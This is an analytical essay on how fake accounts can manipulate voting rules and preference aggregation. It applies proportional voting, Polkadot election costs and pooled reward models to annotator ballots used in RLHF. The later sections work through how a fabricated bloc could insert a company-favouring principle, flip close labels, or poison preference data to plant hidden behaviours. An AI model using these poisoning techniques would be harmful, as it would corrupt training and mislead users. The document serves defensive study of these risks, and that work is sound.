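A designer can choose only p. Even with p = 0, the most responsive setting, the ballots have little influence. Suppose there are ten options and all 1,000 annotators rank the same one first. That option can win only if it is in the pair, which happens with probability 2/10, so it wins 20% of the time, compared with 10% in a blind draw. If a single annotator ranks it last instead, the ballots disagree about every pair that contains it, and its chance falls to 10%, the same as in a blind draw. Conitzer and Yokoo note that with two options, 100 votes against one give the majority's choice a 50% chance.

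Unanimity withstands false names where majority does not, because no number of extra ballots for A can remove someone else's vote for B. Strategyproofness alone is much less restrictive. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, it allows a majority vote between two randomly drawn options, or a rule that adopts the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot. Extra ballots can swing the majority vote, and they raise the attacker's chance of being drawn under the second rule. Under that rule, someone who casts 100 of 1,000 ballots would decide the outcome 10% of the time.

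*Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness* (Bu, 2013) shows that an anonymous, strategyproof rule is also false-name-proof if it is population-monotonic, meaning that the arrival of new voters never makes anyone already present better off. If voters are never indifferent, every false-name-proof rule has all three properties. Population monotonicity is a strange requirement for a vote, because it means that people who share your view cannot help you by turning up. The median rule violates it, because newcomers who enter 2 help the annotator who was already at 2.

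Bonifacio and Fioravanti combine Bu's result with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof rule that lets three or more options win must be a dictatorship. A dictatorship is not anonymous, so if voters may hold any strict ranking, no deterministic false-name-proof rule can let three or more options win.

These results assume that an extra ballot costs nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) relax this assumption in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*.

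### Adopting principles one at a time

The theorem of Fioravanti and Massó comes closer to the case of a list of principles, which has many entries. Voters choose any subset of a list of objects. Their preferences are separable, which means that adding an object improves a set for a voter exactly when the voter likes that object on its own. If the rule is strategyproof and false-name-proof, and every subset is a possible outcome, then each object either needs only one vote to be included or needs the vote of everyone taking part.

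A small case shows why no threshold between one vote and unanimity prevents both supporters and opponents from gaining by opening extra accounts. Suppose a principle needs five votes out of ten to pass. If it has four, a supporter can open another account and vote for it again, making it five out of 11. To block this, the threshold among 11 voters must be at least six. If the principle has five votes out of ten, an opponent can open another account and vote against it, which also makes it five out of 11. To block this, the threshold among 11 voters must be at most five, which contradicts the first requirement. The two extremes avoid the conflict because a principle that fails when one vote is enough has no supporters to open extra accounts, and a principle that passes when unanimity is required has no opponents to do so.

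Fake accounts are useless under these rules only because any one of 1,000 annotators could already put a principle on the list or keep one off it. The theorem also covers more ordinary procedures, such as adopting every principle with at least 60% approval. That rule is strategyproof and can produce any subset of principles, so it cannot be false-name-proof.

The theorem does not cover a slate of ten, because it requires every subset of the options to be a possible outcome, and a slate must contain exactly ten. Including one option on a slate means excluding another, so an option has no threshold of its own and the five-out-of-11 argument does not apply. The theorem therefore does not prove that no false-name-proof rule can fill a slate. For instance, a rule that always selects the same ten principles is false-name-proof, though useless.

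Separability also restricts which preferences voters may hold. It rules out, for example, someone who wants the list to include either the principle that a model should ask a clarifying question first or the principle that it should answer at once, but not both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that if voters may hold such preferences, no rule satisfies both false-name-proofness and participation along with three modest requirements: that every subset can be chosen, that the rule uses only each voter's favourite subset, and that it treats objects alike. With separable preferences, the one-vote rule and the unanimity rule meet all five conditions.

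### Why justified representation rewards a second ballot

For slates, the conflict with proportionality follows from the definitions. Suppose there are k ≥ 2 seats and k + 1 annotators, each of whom approves one option that nobody else approves.

1. The slate has only k places, so at least one annotator gets nothing. Call that annotator's option x.
2. The annotator opens a second account and approves only x again. There are now k + 2 ballots, and the quota is (k + 2)/k = 1 + 2/k. Since k is at least 2, the quota is at most 2.
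3. Two ballots now approve x, which is enough for a 1-cohesive group. Neither approves anything else, so JR requires x to be on the slate.

The annotator has gained a seat by copying a ballot, so no rule that satisfies JR, PJR, EJR or EJR+ is false-name-proof. Aziz and colleagues proved that every set of ballots has a slate satisfying JR, so the problem is not that JR asks for a slate that cannot exist. The argument fails at step 2 if there is only one seat, because the quota for three ballots is then three, and two matching ballots fall short of it.

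The same thing can happen in a large electorate. Suppose 990 annotators form 11 groups of 90, and each group approves only its own option. With ten seats, at least one group's option is left out. If a member of that group opens ten more accounts and copies their ballot, there are 1,000 ballots and the quota is 100. Exactly 100 ballots now approve the missing option, so JR requires it to get a seat.

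Choosing the slate at random does not help if every slate the rule might draw satisfies JR. In the original case, k + 1 options compete for k places, so their chances of selection add up to at most k, and at least one has a chance of at most k/(k + 1). After the second ballot, that option is certain to be on the slate. With ten seats, its chance rises from at most 10/11, or about 91%, to 100%. This argument does not apply to rules that are proportional only on average, but extra ballots also defeat the simplest such rule, which is to draw ballots at random.

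The argument establishes that somebody sometimes gains, and it gives no estimate of how often.

### Peters's theorem about honest identities

If a developer could make sure that each person casts only one ballot, the only manipulation left would be misreporting preferences on that ballot. A plain count of approvals resists this, because approving an option you dislike can only help that option, and leaving out one you like can only hurt it. But the count is not proportional, and no proportional rule can resist manipulation as well.

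Dominik Peters proved this in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (2021), before he proposed proportional voting for RLHF. If a slate has k seats, with k at least three, and there are at least k + 1 options and a number of voters that is a multiple of k, then no rule that always returns a single slate satisfies all of the following.

- Proportionality: suppose any two ballots either are identical or have no option in common. If at least n/k of them approve c and nothing else, c is on the slate.
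- Strategyproofness: no voter can leave out approved options and thereby get a slate with all the approved options they would have had anyway, plus at least one more.
- Weak efficiency: the slate contains no option that nobody approves, as long as the voters approve at least k options between them.

These conditions are deliberately weak. The proportionality condition covers only the clearest case, and the strategyproofness condition covers only voters who leave out candidates they approve of, not those who add false approvals. Peters added the weak efficiency condition in a September 2020 correction, after three readers found a gap in one step of the published proof.

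The core of the argument is an example, found by computer search, with three voters, three seats and four options. Voter 1 approves {a, b}, voter 2 approves {c} and voter 3 approves {d}. The slate must include c and d, and the remaining seat goes to a or b. Suppose it goes to a.

Now let voter 2 approve {a, c}. The slate has to remain {a, c, d}, because otherwise voter 2 could restore it by dropping a from the ballot. Next, let voter 1 approve only b. Proportionality requires b and d, which leaves one seat. In the previous situation, voter 1 approved {a, b} but got only a. If the last seat now went to a, voter 1 could have gotten both by dropping a from the ballot. So the last seat goes to c.

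Five more rounds of this kind lead to the ballots {b}, {c} and {a, d}, with the slate {a, b, c}. If voter 1 goes back to approving {a, b}, the slate stays the same, and voter 3, who approves a and d, gets only a. By dropping a, voter 3 can restore the original ballots, for which the slate was {a, c, d}, and get both candidates, so the rule is manipulable. If the first free seat had gone to b instead, the same argument would work with a and b swapped.

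With ten seats, the theorem covers 1,000 annotators but not 1,001, because the number of annotators must be a multiple of the number of seats. For some small electorates that don't meet this requirement, the computer search finds a rule that satisfies the conditions. Peters closes much of this gap by using the smaller Droop quota. If a rule must select an option whenever a Droop quota of voters approve only that option, the impossibility holds for every electorate of at least k² voters, or 100 for ten seats. It is not known whether the impossibility also holds for all large electorates with the ordinary quota. With two seats and an odd number of voters, the plain approval count satisfies JR and is strategyproof. If the number of voters is even and there are at least four options, no weakly efficient rule meets a slightly stronger pair of conditions.

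The conflict remains when an option can fill several seats, as statements can in *Generative Social Choice*. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) proves this for anonymous rules. The paper also shows that Chamberlin–Courant partly avoids the conflict, because a voter who approves nothing on the slate cannot gain by lying. No other rule in the family that includes PAV combines this property with even weak representation. However, Chamberlin–Courant satisfies JR, so the previous argument still applies to it, and the annotator who got nothing there could gain by casting a second ballot, though not by lying on a single one.

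Some voting rules can be manipulated more often than others. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* describes an experiment that measured the fraction of voting profiles in which at least one voter had an incentive to misreport. Rules that favour small groups more strongly than PAV does were manipulable most often.

### Leaving out popular options and dividing approvals

The easiest way to exploit a proportional rule is to leave out an option that will win anyway, which voting theorists call free-riding. PAV gives a voter less weight as more of their approved options win, so a voter who hides a sure winner looks worse off and gets more weight for their other options. In Peters's example, three voters approve {a, b, c}, two approve {a, b, d}, and there are three seats. PAV selects {a, b, c}. If one of the two supporters of d approves only d, PAV selects {a, b, d}, and that voter gets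 all three options they like.

A coordinated bloc can do this on a larger scale. Suppose 100 annotators use PAV to choose two principles. All support a, 60 also support b, and the other 40 also support c. The table gives the PAV score of each possible slate.

| Ballots | {a, b} | {a, c} | {b, c} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 130 | 120 | 100 | {a, b} |
| 21 of the 40 approve only c | 109 | 109.5 | 100 | {a, c} |
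| All 100 leave out a | 60 | 40 | 100 | {b, c} |

In the second row, the smaller group has replaced b with c and kept a. It was not guaranteed c, since 40 is below the quota of 50. Every ballot still lists only principles that its author supports, so nobody could identify a false approval.

To do this safely, at least one of the bloc's 40 members should keep approving a. If all 40 left it out, {a, c} and {b, c} would tie at 100 and the tie-break might remove a. The manipulation also depends on the other annotators staying honest. If everyone in both groups leaves out a, the slate will lack the one principle that all 100 annotators support.

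A group can gain by dividing its approvals even when no popular option is involved. Chamberlin–Courant counts only a voter's first approved winner, so a group with identical ballots gets few seats for its size. Suppose 70 annotators approve {x, y}, 30 approve {z}, and there are two seats. The rule selects z and either x or y, so all 100 annotators have an approved winner. If 35 of the 70 instead approve only x and the other 35 approve only y, the group takes both seats, because {x, y} satisfies 70 ballots and any slate with z satisfies 65. PAV would have given the group both seats with identical ballots, so here the division only offsets Chamberlin–Courant's disadvantage to large groups.

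A plain approval count resists manipulation by a single annotator, but not by groups that trade approvals. Suppose there are two seats, options p and q have 100 approvals each, and options a and b have 95 each. Ten of a's supporters approve only a, and ten of b's supporters approve only b. If each group also approves the other's option, a and b rise to 105 approvals each and take both seats. All 20 annotators now have their original choice on the slate, and none of them could have gained alone.

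*An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) considers rules that select a fixed number of options and, if all voters approve the same slate, choose that slate. Under every such rule, a coalition can sometimes misreport its preferences so that at least one member gains and none loses. The theorem does not assume proportionality, so switching to a less proportional rule would not fully remove the vulnerability to coordinated blocs.

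### Whether difficulty protects a vote

One reply to all these theorems is that they show only that a successful manipulation exists. An attacker still has to find it, which may take too much computation or require knowledge of other people's ballots.

*Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) provides some evidence for this reply. It studies voters who decide many issues under rules that aim to be fair across all of them, much like Dominik Peters's idea of treating each RLHF prompt as a round of voting. Free-riding here means opposing an option that is certain to win, and it is possible under almost every rule. But determining whether a voter can free-ride on a given issue is computationally hard, even if the voter knows which option will win. Under some rules, free-riding can also leave the voter less satisfied with later decisions.

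However, hardness results of this kind describe the worst case, and an attacker does not need to solve the worst case or find the best manipulation. A bloc could try a few simple omissions on simulated ballots and use whichever works. A result by Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* suggests that someone with fake accounts can avoid the hard problem altogether. They ask how many extra copies of a voter's honest ballot would serve the voter at least as well as the best possible lie. They imagine these copies coming from like-minded neighbours whom the voter drives to the polls, but ballots from fake accounts would work just as well.

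Their results cover elections in which voters rank m candidates and one wins. Under the Borda count, m − 2 copies are always enough, however many people vote. With ten candidates, an attacker who can open eight more accounts therefore gains nothing by lying. Under plurality voting, the number needed can be about half the electorate, and under instant runoff it can be nearly all of it. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win can guarantee fewer than m − 2 copies for electorates of every size. They have not extended the measure to slates, so there is no figure for PAV or the other proportional rules.

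Lack of information is a more serious obstacle for a lone annotator. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* measures how many other ballots a voter has to know before leaving out an option is safe, meaning it can help and cannot hurt the voter, whatever the remaining ballots contain. Under PAV with n voters and k seats, knowing n/k ballots (rounded up) can be enough, because a full quota of known supporters already secures the option the voter wants to omit. With 1,000 voters and ten seats, knowing 100 ballots can be enough, but a voter who knows 89 or fewer never has a safe omission.

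The paper also defines a variant of PAV that raises this barrier. Its weights fall more slowly than PAV's 1, 1/2, 1/3, and a parameter d sets how slowly. With d = 2, a voter who knows up to 152 of the 1,000 ballots has no safe omission, and as d grows the limit approaches half the electorate. But the variant also raises the threshold that honest minorities such as the deaf association face.

These limits protect against a cautious individual. Somebody willing to take a risk can act on less information, and members of an organised bloc can tell one another how they will vote. In a bloc of 101 annotators who share their plans, each member knows 100 other ballots, which is enough for a safe omission if those 100 all approve only the popular option. A sybil attacker needs even less information, because under a rule that satisfies JR, a quota of fake ballots approving only one principle gets that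 principle selected, whatever the honest annotators approve.

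## How much a fake bloc gains under different voting rules

Every proportional rule is vulnerable to fake ballots, but the rules differ in how many seats a bloc can take beyond the first and whether it gains by splitting up.

Cevallos and Stewart (2021), in *A Verifiably Secure and Proportional Committee Election Rule*, study whether a group can get too many seats, while most work on proportional rules focuses on groups that get too few. They had in mind blockchains such as Polkadot, where an attacker who wins enough seats can disrupt the network. They assume the attacker can create any number of voters and candidates but owns only a fixed amount of the tokens that give ballots their weight.

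### Support behind each seat

For any set T of options on a slate W, let w(T) be the total weight of the ballots that approve at least one option in T. The average backing per seat in T is w(T)/|T|, and the slate's score is the lowest such average:

score(W) = min w(T)/|T|, over all non-empty T ⊆ W.

The aim is to find the slate of k options with the highest score. Cevallos and Stewart prove that this is the same as maximin support, an objective that *The Maximin Support Method* (2016) introduced. Under maximin support, each voter's weight can be split in any proportions among the options on the slate that the voter approves. The slate's score is the support of its least supported option when the weights are split to make that support as large as possible.

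In the earlier profile of eight annotators and four seats, the slate {a, e, f, g} satisfies JR but scores only 4/3, because just four ballots approve anything in {e, f, g}. The slate {a, b, e, g} scores 2, the highest possible score when eight ballots support four seats.

Suppose an attacker controls ballots with total weight b, and r seats go to options that nobody else approves. The set T of those r options has w(T) at most b, so the slate's score is at most b/r. The attacker therefore holds at most b/score(W) seats. The attacker's total weight appears in this limit, but the number of accounts and the number of options the attacker submits do not.

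The limit depends on how much support honest ballots can provide. In the earlier extreme case of scattered honest ballots, maximin support also gives the whole slate to the 100 fakes, because each fake option has ten approvers and each honest option has nine.

### Splitting a fixed weight

Cevallos and Stewart also require PJR, partly because they consider it more resistant to sybils than JR. Suppose there are ten seats and 1,000 tokens, so the quota is 100. One owner has 300 tokens and approves x, y and z. The other 700 tokens belong to nine groups with 77 or 78 each, and each group approves one option of its own.

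JR guarantees the owner only one seat. Chamberlin–Courant, which satisfies JR but not PJR, gives the owner exactly one, because a slate with x and the nine other options gives everyone an approved option. If the owner splits the tokens into three accounts of 100, one approving only x, one only y and one only z, each account meets the quota. JR then requires all three options to be on the slate. PJR already guarantees the owner all three with a single account, so splitting adds nothing to the guarantee.

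This argument assumes that a new account only divides weight its owner already has. If every new account has its own full ballot, as an annotator's account normally would, opening accounts increases the bloc's total weight, and the bloc benefits from that under PJR just as it does under JR.

An attacker can gain from clever splitting under some rules outside the PJR family, even when the total weight is fixed. Boehmer and colleagues found such a case for sequential PAV, which fills the slate by repeatedly adding the option that raises the PAV score most. Suppose an attacker wants three seats, and each of their options must add at least 90 points to beat the honest options. The attacker can win all three with 270 fakes, either by having a separate group of 90 approve each option or by having every fake approve all three. But 240 fakes are enough, not counting a ballot or two to settle ties,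 if they form four groups of 60 that approve {x, y}, {x, z}, {y} and {z}. The rule first adds x for 120 points, and y and z then add 90 points each.

### What Phragmms guarantees

Cevallos and Stewart prove that finding a slate whose maximin support is within a factor of 1.2 of the optimum is NP-hard, so practical rules can only guarantee a looser approximation.

The maximin support method fills the slate one seat at a time. For each seat, it tries every remaining option, redistributes the voters' support as evenly as possible, and keeps the option that leaves the least supported seat with the most support. The method satisfies PJR, and Cevallos and Stewart show that the least supported seat always gets at least half of the highest support any slate could give it. However, the method is too slow to run on a blockchain.

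Their own rule, Phragmms, is a faster compromise between this method and sequential Phragmén. It scores each remaining option by the most support the option could receive through small local shifts that leave every selected option with at least that much. It then adds the highest-scoring option, redistributes support evenly, and repeats. Phragmms satisfies PJR and is a 3.15-approximation for maximin support, meaning its maximin support is at least the best possible value divided by 3.15. A quick check of the finished slate can confirm both properties, even if an untrusted party ran the rule.

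Suppose all 900 honest annotators approve the same ten principles, so that each principle could have a support of 90. An attacker adds 100 fake annotators who approve only principles that nobody else approves. Under exact maximin support, the attacker gets at most one seat, because two seats would leave only 50 ballots behind each of the attacker's principles. The attacker can get at most two seats under the maximin support method and three under Phragmms. PJR guarantees the attacker one seat in every case.

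PAV, sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares have no fixed ceiling of this kind. Cevallos and Stewart show this with an election for k seats, in which there are k honest voters and one attacker, who approves k options of their own. The first honest voter approves only c₁, the second approves c₁ and c₂, and so on until the last approves all of c₁ to cₖ. A slate of the k honest options would have one full ballot behind every seat. With 100 seats, the attacker's one ballot out of 101 wins nine seats under PAV and three under sequential Phragmén. The attacker also wins three under the Method of Equal Shares if sequential Phragmén fills its remaining seats.

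PAV gives the attacker so many seats because the last honest options appeal only to people who already like most of the slate. Option c₉₁ has ten approvers, each of whom already has 90 approved options on the slate, so it adds 10/91 of a point. A ninth seat for the attacker adds slightly more, 1/9. The attacker's seats grow roughly with the square root of the slate's length under PAV and at least with its logarithm under the other two rules. Under Phragmms they never exceed three in this example. At 100 seats, Phragmms does no better than sequential Phragmén. The nested ballots in this example are also artificial.

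### The conflict with EJR

No rule can always satisfy EJR and maximise maximin support. An example with eight annotators and four seats again shows why. Annotators 1 to 4 each approve a single option, a, b, c and d respectively. Annotators 5 to 8 also approve a, b, c and d respectively, but each of them approves e and f as well.

Two ballots support each seat on the slate {a, b, c, d}, which is the best possible score. But annotators 5 to 8 make up two quotas and approve two options in common, so EJR requires at least one of them to have two approved options on the slate, and each has only one. Any slate that satisfies EJR has to drop a, b, c or d, which leaves one of the first four annotators with no approved option. At most seven ballots then support the four seats, so the score is at most 1.75.

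*Completing Priceable Committees* (2023) constructs an election with a larger loss, in which every EJR slate reaches at most about two thirds of the best score. It also shows that if the approvers of a partial slate have paid for it out of equal budgets, filling the remaining seats with the maximin support method always reaches at least half of the best score. The Method of Equal Shares produces such a partial slate, which already satisfies EJR. A developer who requires EJR can therefore have the same worst-case ceiling as the maximin support method, even though EJR can rule out the best score.

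### Identical ballots and upper quotas

A bloc can also gain just by casting more uniform ballots than everyone else. In *Beyond Lower Quota*, Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues (2026) simulated two groups of 50 voters electing ten candidates. Voters and candidates were points on a plane, and each voter approved the ten nearest candidates. One group had exactly ten candidates nearby, so its members all cast the same ballot, while the other had 90 nearby, so its ballots varied.

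Over 1,000 simulated elections, the uniform group won an average of 6.5 of the ten seats under PAV and 6.6 under sequential Phragmén. Under the Method of Equal Shares it won between 6.6 and 8.3, depending on how the remaining seats were filled. Baychkov and colleagues note that a group could produce the same pattern by coordinating on ten candidates. With half the ballots, it would then win well over half the seats, although the simulation does not show how varied real annotators' ballots would be.

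Sainte-Laguë Approval Voting, which replaces PAV's weights with 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, gave the uniform group only 5.1 seats. Baychkov and colleagues also study a stricter rule, Adams-AV, which stops a group from exceeding its upper quota, its proportional share of the seats rounded up. The maximin support method does not ensure this, because when voters form separate parties, it and PAV both reduce to D'Hondt's method, which many countries use to allocate parliamentary seats. D'Hondt's method can give a large party more than its upper quota.

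These alternatives are stricter on a united bloc, but an attacker can gain by dividing it. Suppose 900 honest annotators form three parties of 300, each with ten options of its own, and the slate has ten seats. The table gives the number of fake annotators an attacker needs if ties go against the attacker.

| Method | One seat | Seven seats as one party | Seven seats as seven parties |
|---|---|---|---|
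| D'Hondt (PAV, maximin support method) | 76 | 1,051 | 1,057 |
| Sainte-Laguë | 43 | 1,301 | 707 |
| Adams | 1 | 1,801 | 7 |

Under D'Hondt, the attacker's single party casts 54% of the ballots and takes 70% of the seats. Under the Adams method, a single party would need far more fakes to take that share. But Adams gives every party a first seat before any party gets a second, so seven fakes that each approve a different option take seven of the ten seats. No party exceeds its upper quota, because the seven ballots count as seven tiny parties even though one attacker controls them all. Dividing the bloc gains nothing under D'Hondt, so a developer who expects sybils has reason to prefer a rule that behaves like D'Hondt over one that is stricter about upper quotas.

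### What capturing Polkadot's slate would cost

The best evidence on real ballots comes from Boehmer and colleagues' study of 496 Polkadot elections held between July 2021 and May 2023. Each had 18,202 to 48,025 voters and around a thousand candidates for 300 seats. They calculated how much new stake an outsider would need to add to replace a given number of winners with new candidates, if all other ballots stayed the same. The table gives this as a fraction of the stake already voting. Its last column gives the guaranteed price from the earlier cost formula, ℓ/(k − ℓ).

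| Seats replaced | Approval count | Sequential Phragmén | Cost formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
| 100 (a third) | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 150 (half) | 0.27 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Winning a single seat takes about a quarter as much stake under sequential Phragmén as under a plain approval count. But winning a third of the seats, enough to endanger the network, takes nearly three times as much. Sequential Phragmén requires more stake than the approval count once an attacker seeks four or more seats. Boehmer and colleagues found much the same on Kusama, a related network, where replacing a third of 1,000 seats takes 0.22 of the existing stake under the approval count and 0.43 under sequential Phragmén.

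This is because an approval count lets the same ballot support many winners at full strength, while Phragmén's rule reduces a ballot's influence each time it helps elect a winner. Boehmer and colleagues show that captures under the approval count would be even cheaper without Polkadot's limit of 16 approvals per ballot.

Annotators would often have no such limit. Suppose the ten most popular principles among 900 honest annotators have between 300 and 600 approvals each. Under a plain count, an attacker needs 301 fakes to take one place, but 601 fakes who all approve the same ten new principles take the entire list. Under a rule that satisfies PJR, 100 fakes guarantee one place and 601 guarantee only four. Proportional rules thus lower the number of fakes needed to take one place but raise the number needed to take most of the list. The better choice depends on whether one bad principle would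 do serious harm or the attacker needs control of most of the list.

Under sequential Phragmén, an attacker needs about a fifth less stake than the formula gives, because some of the existing voters' money goes unspent. In the weighted version of the rule, the existing voters together earn one unit of money per unit of time, and a seat costs one unit. To take ℓ seats, the attacker has to buy ℓ candidates before the existing voters buy their (k − ℓ + 1)th seat. If the existing voters would buy that seat at time t, the attacker needs a stake of ℓ/t.

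If every voter could always spend all their money, the existing voters would reach the 201st seat at time 201, and replacing a third would take 100/201 as many fake voters as existing ones, almost the formula's 0.50. The actual ratio was 0.40, which means the existing voters reached that seat at about time 250. They reached the 151st seat at about time 190 instead of 151, and the 300th at about 370 instead of 300. They were slower because some were still saving for candidates they could not yet afford, and others had no unelected candidates left to buy.

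This reduction is small compared with the scattered example, where ten fakes achieved what would otherwise take 100, so Polkadot's ballots are evidently much more concentrated. On average, the 31 largest voters hold more than half of the voting weight, and many are companies that back their own candidates. Honest annotators with equal weights could well leave more support unused, and a bloc would then need fewer fakes to win a seat. Nobody has measured this on preference data.

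The choice among proportional rules mattered little on Polkadot. Sequential Phragmén and Phragmms have the same replacement costs to two digits, and their average maximin support is 0.00270 and 0.00272. Phragmms has a stronger guarantee, but it protects against unusual ballots that did not appear in these elections. Boehmer and colleagues give no replacement costs for sequential PAV or the Method of Equal Shares. These rules are harder to analyse because an attacker's best ballots are more complicated or because new voters change everyone's budget.

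### When one approval changes the whole slate

A result about robustness seems to contradict the Polkadot figures. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek, 2026) shows that when one voter adds one approval, at most one member of the slate can change under a plain approval count, but all k can change under PAV, Chamberlin–Courant, the step-by-step versions of both, and sequential Phragmén.

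Their example has two sets of options, a₁ to aₖ and b₁ to bₖ. For every pair of one a and one b, one voter approves only those two. One more voter approves nothing. With ten seats (k = 10), there are 101 voters, and every option has ten approvals. The set of ten a's and the set of ten b's tie under PAV with 100 points each.

If the additional voter approves a₁, the slate of all a's scores 101. Any slate containing both a₁ and a b scores less, because one voter approves both and PAV counts that voter's second approved option as only a half. So the a's win all ten seats outright, although the ten b's could have won them before this voter was added.

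Under sequential Phragmén, the supporters of a₁ can now afford it first, at time 1/11. Buying it uses up the savings of one supporter of every b. The remaining a's each still have ten supporters with all their savings, so they all become affordable at time 1/10, before any b does.

This worst case depends on an exact tie, where the additional voter's one approval decides between two slates that already have equal support. If that voter approved a new option x instead, x would have one approver against ten for each of the others and would not win. The Polkadot calculation measures the cost of electing new candidates whom only the attacker supports, and that cost rises with every seat. A few fakes can therefore greatly affect which honest options win when the result is close, even though they cannot fill the slate with their own.

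Such close results may be hard to recognise. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that finding how many added approvals would change the result is computationally hard in general for the proportional rules they study, but easy for an approval count. A developer could still add random approvals and rerun the rule to see how stable the slate is, but this could miss the particular ballots an attacker would choose.

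### Stake and accounts

The Polkadot costs are in tokens, and an attacker cannot get more tokens by opening more accounts. To replace a third of the slate under sequential Phragmén, the attacker has to acquire new stake equal to 40% of the stake already voting. Boehmer and colleagues estimate that this is roughly all the stake that was not voting.

When the study's data were collected, voters could also lose stake if a candidate they supported broke the rules. A referendum titled *Staking Configuration Update* proposed to end these penalties on the grounds that elected operators now have to put up a minimum stake of their own. *Polkadot Socials Daily Digest* (2026) reported on 7 July 2026 that the change had taken effect, and that voters could withdraw their stake after about two days instead of 28. Voters' tokens are therefore at less risk than the study assumed, but an attacker still has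 to own or control the tokens, and any operators the attacker gets elected can still lose their own stake.

Annotators' ballots normally all have the same weight, however much each annotator has invested. If the Polkadot ratio of 0.40 held for a slate chosen by 900 annotators, an attacker would need 360 extra accounts to capture a third of the slate. The voting rule determines how many accounts are needed but doesn't affect the cost of each one. Obtaining them might be a serious obstacle if each account required a separate person, and a minor one if a single person could open them all for very little money.

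## How a fabricated group affects a trained model

In the opening case, 100 fake ballots out of 1,000 win one place on a list of ten principles. How much the attacker gains from that place depends on how training turns the list into behaviour. Standard RLHF has no such list, so a fabricated group has to influence the reward model instead.

### From a slate to a model

Suppose the developer trains on pairs of responses, and a language model labels each pair by applying one principle, drawn at random from the list of ten. The attacker's principle favours one company's products, and the model uses it for a tenth of the labels. On most prompts it makes no difference. But when a user asks what to buy, both responses may be equally honest and helpful, so labels based on the other nine principles split evenly. The response that recommends the company then gets 10% of the labels from the attacker's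 principle and half of the remaining 90%, or 55% in total.

A reward model fitted to these labels scores that response higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Reinforcement learning can amplify this small difference. If the original model gave both responses equally often, the trained model's odds of recommending the company are (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The trained model recommends the company 55% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.1.

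One place in ten could therefore determine most of the model's behaviour on one topic. It could also have almost no effect if the slate included a principle against favouring companies, which would determine another tenth of the labels and restore the even split. PJR and related axioms guarantee a share of the slate, which may differ from the resulting share of the model's behaviour. These figures are calculated, and there seems to be no published experiment that follows a fabricated group from its ballots to a trained model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews systems that learn how to combine preferences, and describes properties such as proportionality in them as "learned—but fragile".

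### One reward model for everyone

When a developer fits one reward model to pooled comparisons, a fabricated group doesn't need to reach a minimum size to change the trained model's behavior. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two responses, where a share 1/2 + ε of annotators prefers y₁ and the rest prefer y₂. For any positive ε, however small, RLHF without a drift penalty produces a model that always gives y₁. If ε is slightly negative, the model always gives y₂. The same happens with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in more than half of comparisons.

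Suppose 460 of 900 honest annotators prefer one response and 440 prefer the other. An attacker who wants the less popular response needs only 21 fakes, or 2.3% of all ballots. If the honest split is 810 to 90, the attacker needs 721. In general, if a share q of honest annotators already prefers the attacker's response, a fake share s wins once

s > (1/2 − q)/(1 − q).

This is 9.1% for q = 45% and 44.4% for q = 10%. A small bloc can therefore decide only close questions.

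Annotators may be closely divided on many questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, and the majority's judgment of whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They were studying careless or unformed answers, not attacks, but the result shows that the majority's judgment can depend on which annotators are counted.

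With more than two responses, a bloc can gain by ranking a strong rival last. In the idealised case, a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores. Each ballot gives a response one point for every other response it beats. Suppose there are ten responses, and all 900 honest annotators rank A first and B second. A gets 900 × 9 = 8,100 points and B gets 900 × 8 = 7,200. Each fake annotator who ranks B first and A last adds nine points to B and none to A. With 101 fake annotators, B has 8,109 points and wins. NLHF would still choose A, because A beats each of the other responses by 900 votes to 101.

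These examples give every annotator the same weight. In pooled data, each comparison has the same weight instead, so an account that labels ten times as many pairs counts ten times as much unless the developer limits or reweights its labels.

A trained model poorly reflects the preferences of a bloc that opposes everyone else on every question. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained single reward models on simulated annotators from two groups with conflicting preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. At a ratio of two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it was 42%, worse than guessing.

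### What share of bad labels changes a model

Experiments on corrupted preference data suggest that it takes many bad labels to lower a model's overall quality. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped a random fraction of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on it. Halving the average score difference between the better and the worse response took about 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and about 33% for one with 2 billion.

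Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on pairs of responses, the usual quality check, by only 0.9 percentage points, so the check barely reflected the damage. Wu also found that swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. This fits the near-tie example, since honest labels do little to offset false ones on close pairs.

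Narrow changes to a model's behaviour can take far fewer bad labels. *PoisonBench* (2024) varied the corrupted share from 0.01% to 5% and measured how often the trained model mentioned a chosen entity. The frequency rose with the share in a close log-linear relationship, with no threshold below which corruption was harmless. One training method designed for noisy labels was more vulnerable than others to a related attack. *SAFER* (2025) summarises studies from 2024 in which corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and flipping 0.3% of the labels, carefully selected, was enough to manipulate a model. If all annotators label the same number of pairs, five accounts in 1,000 produce 0.5% of the data.

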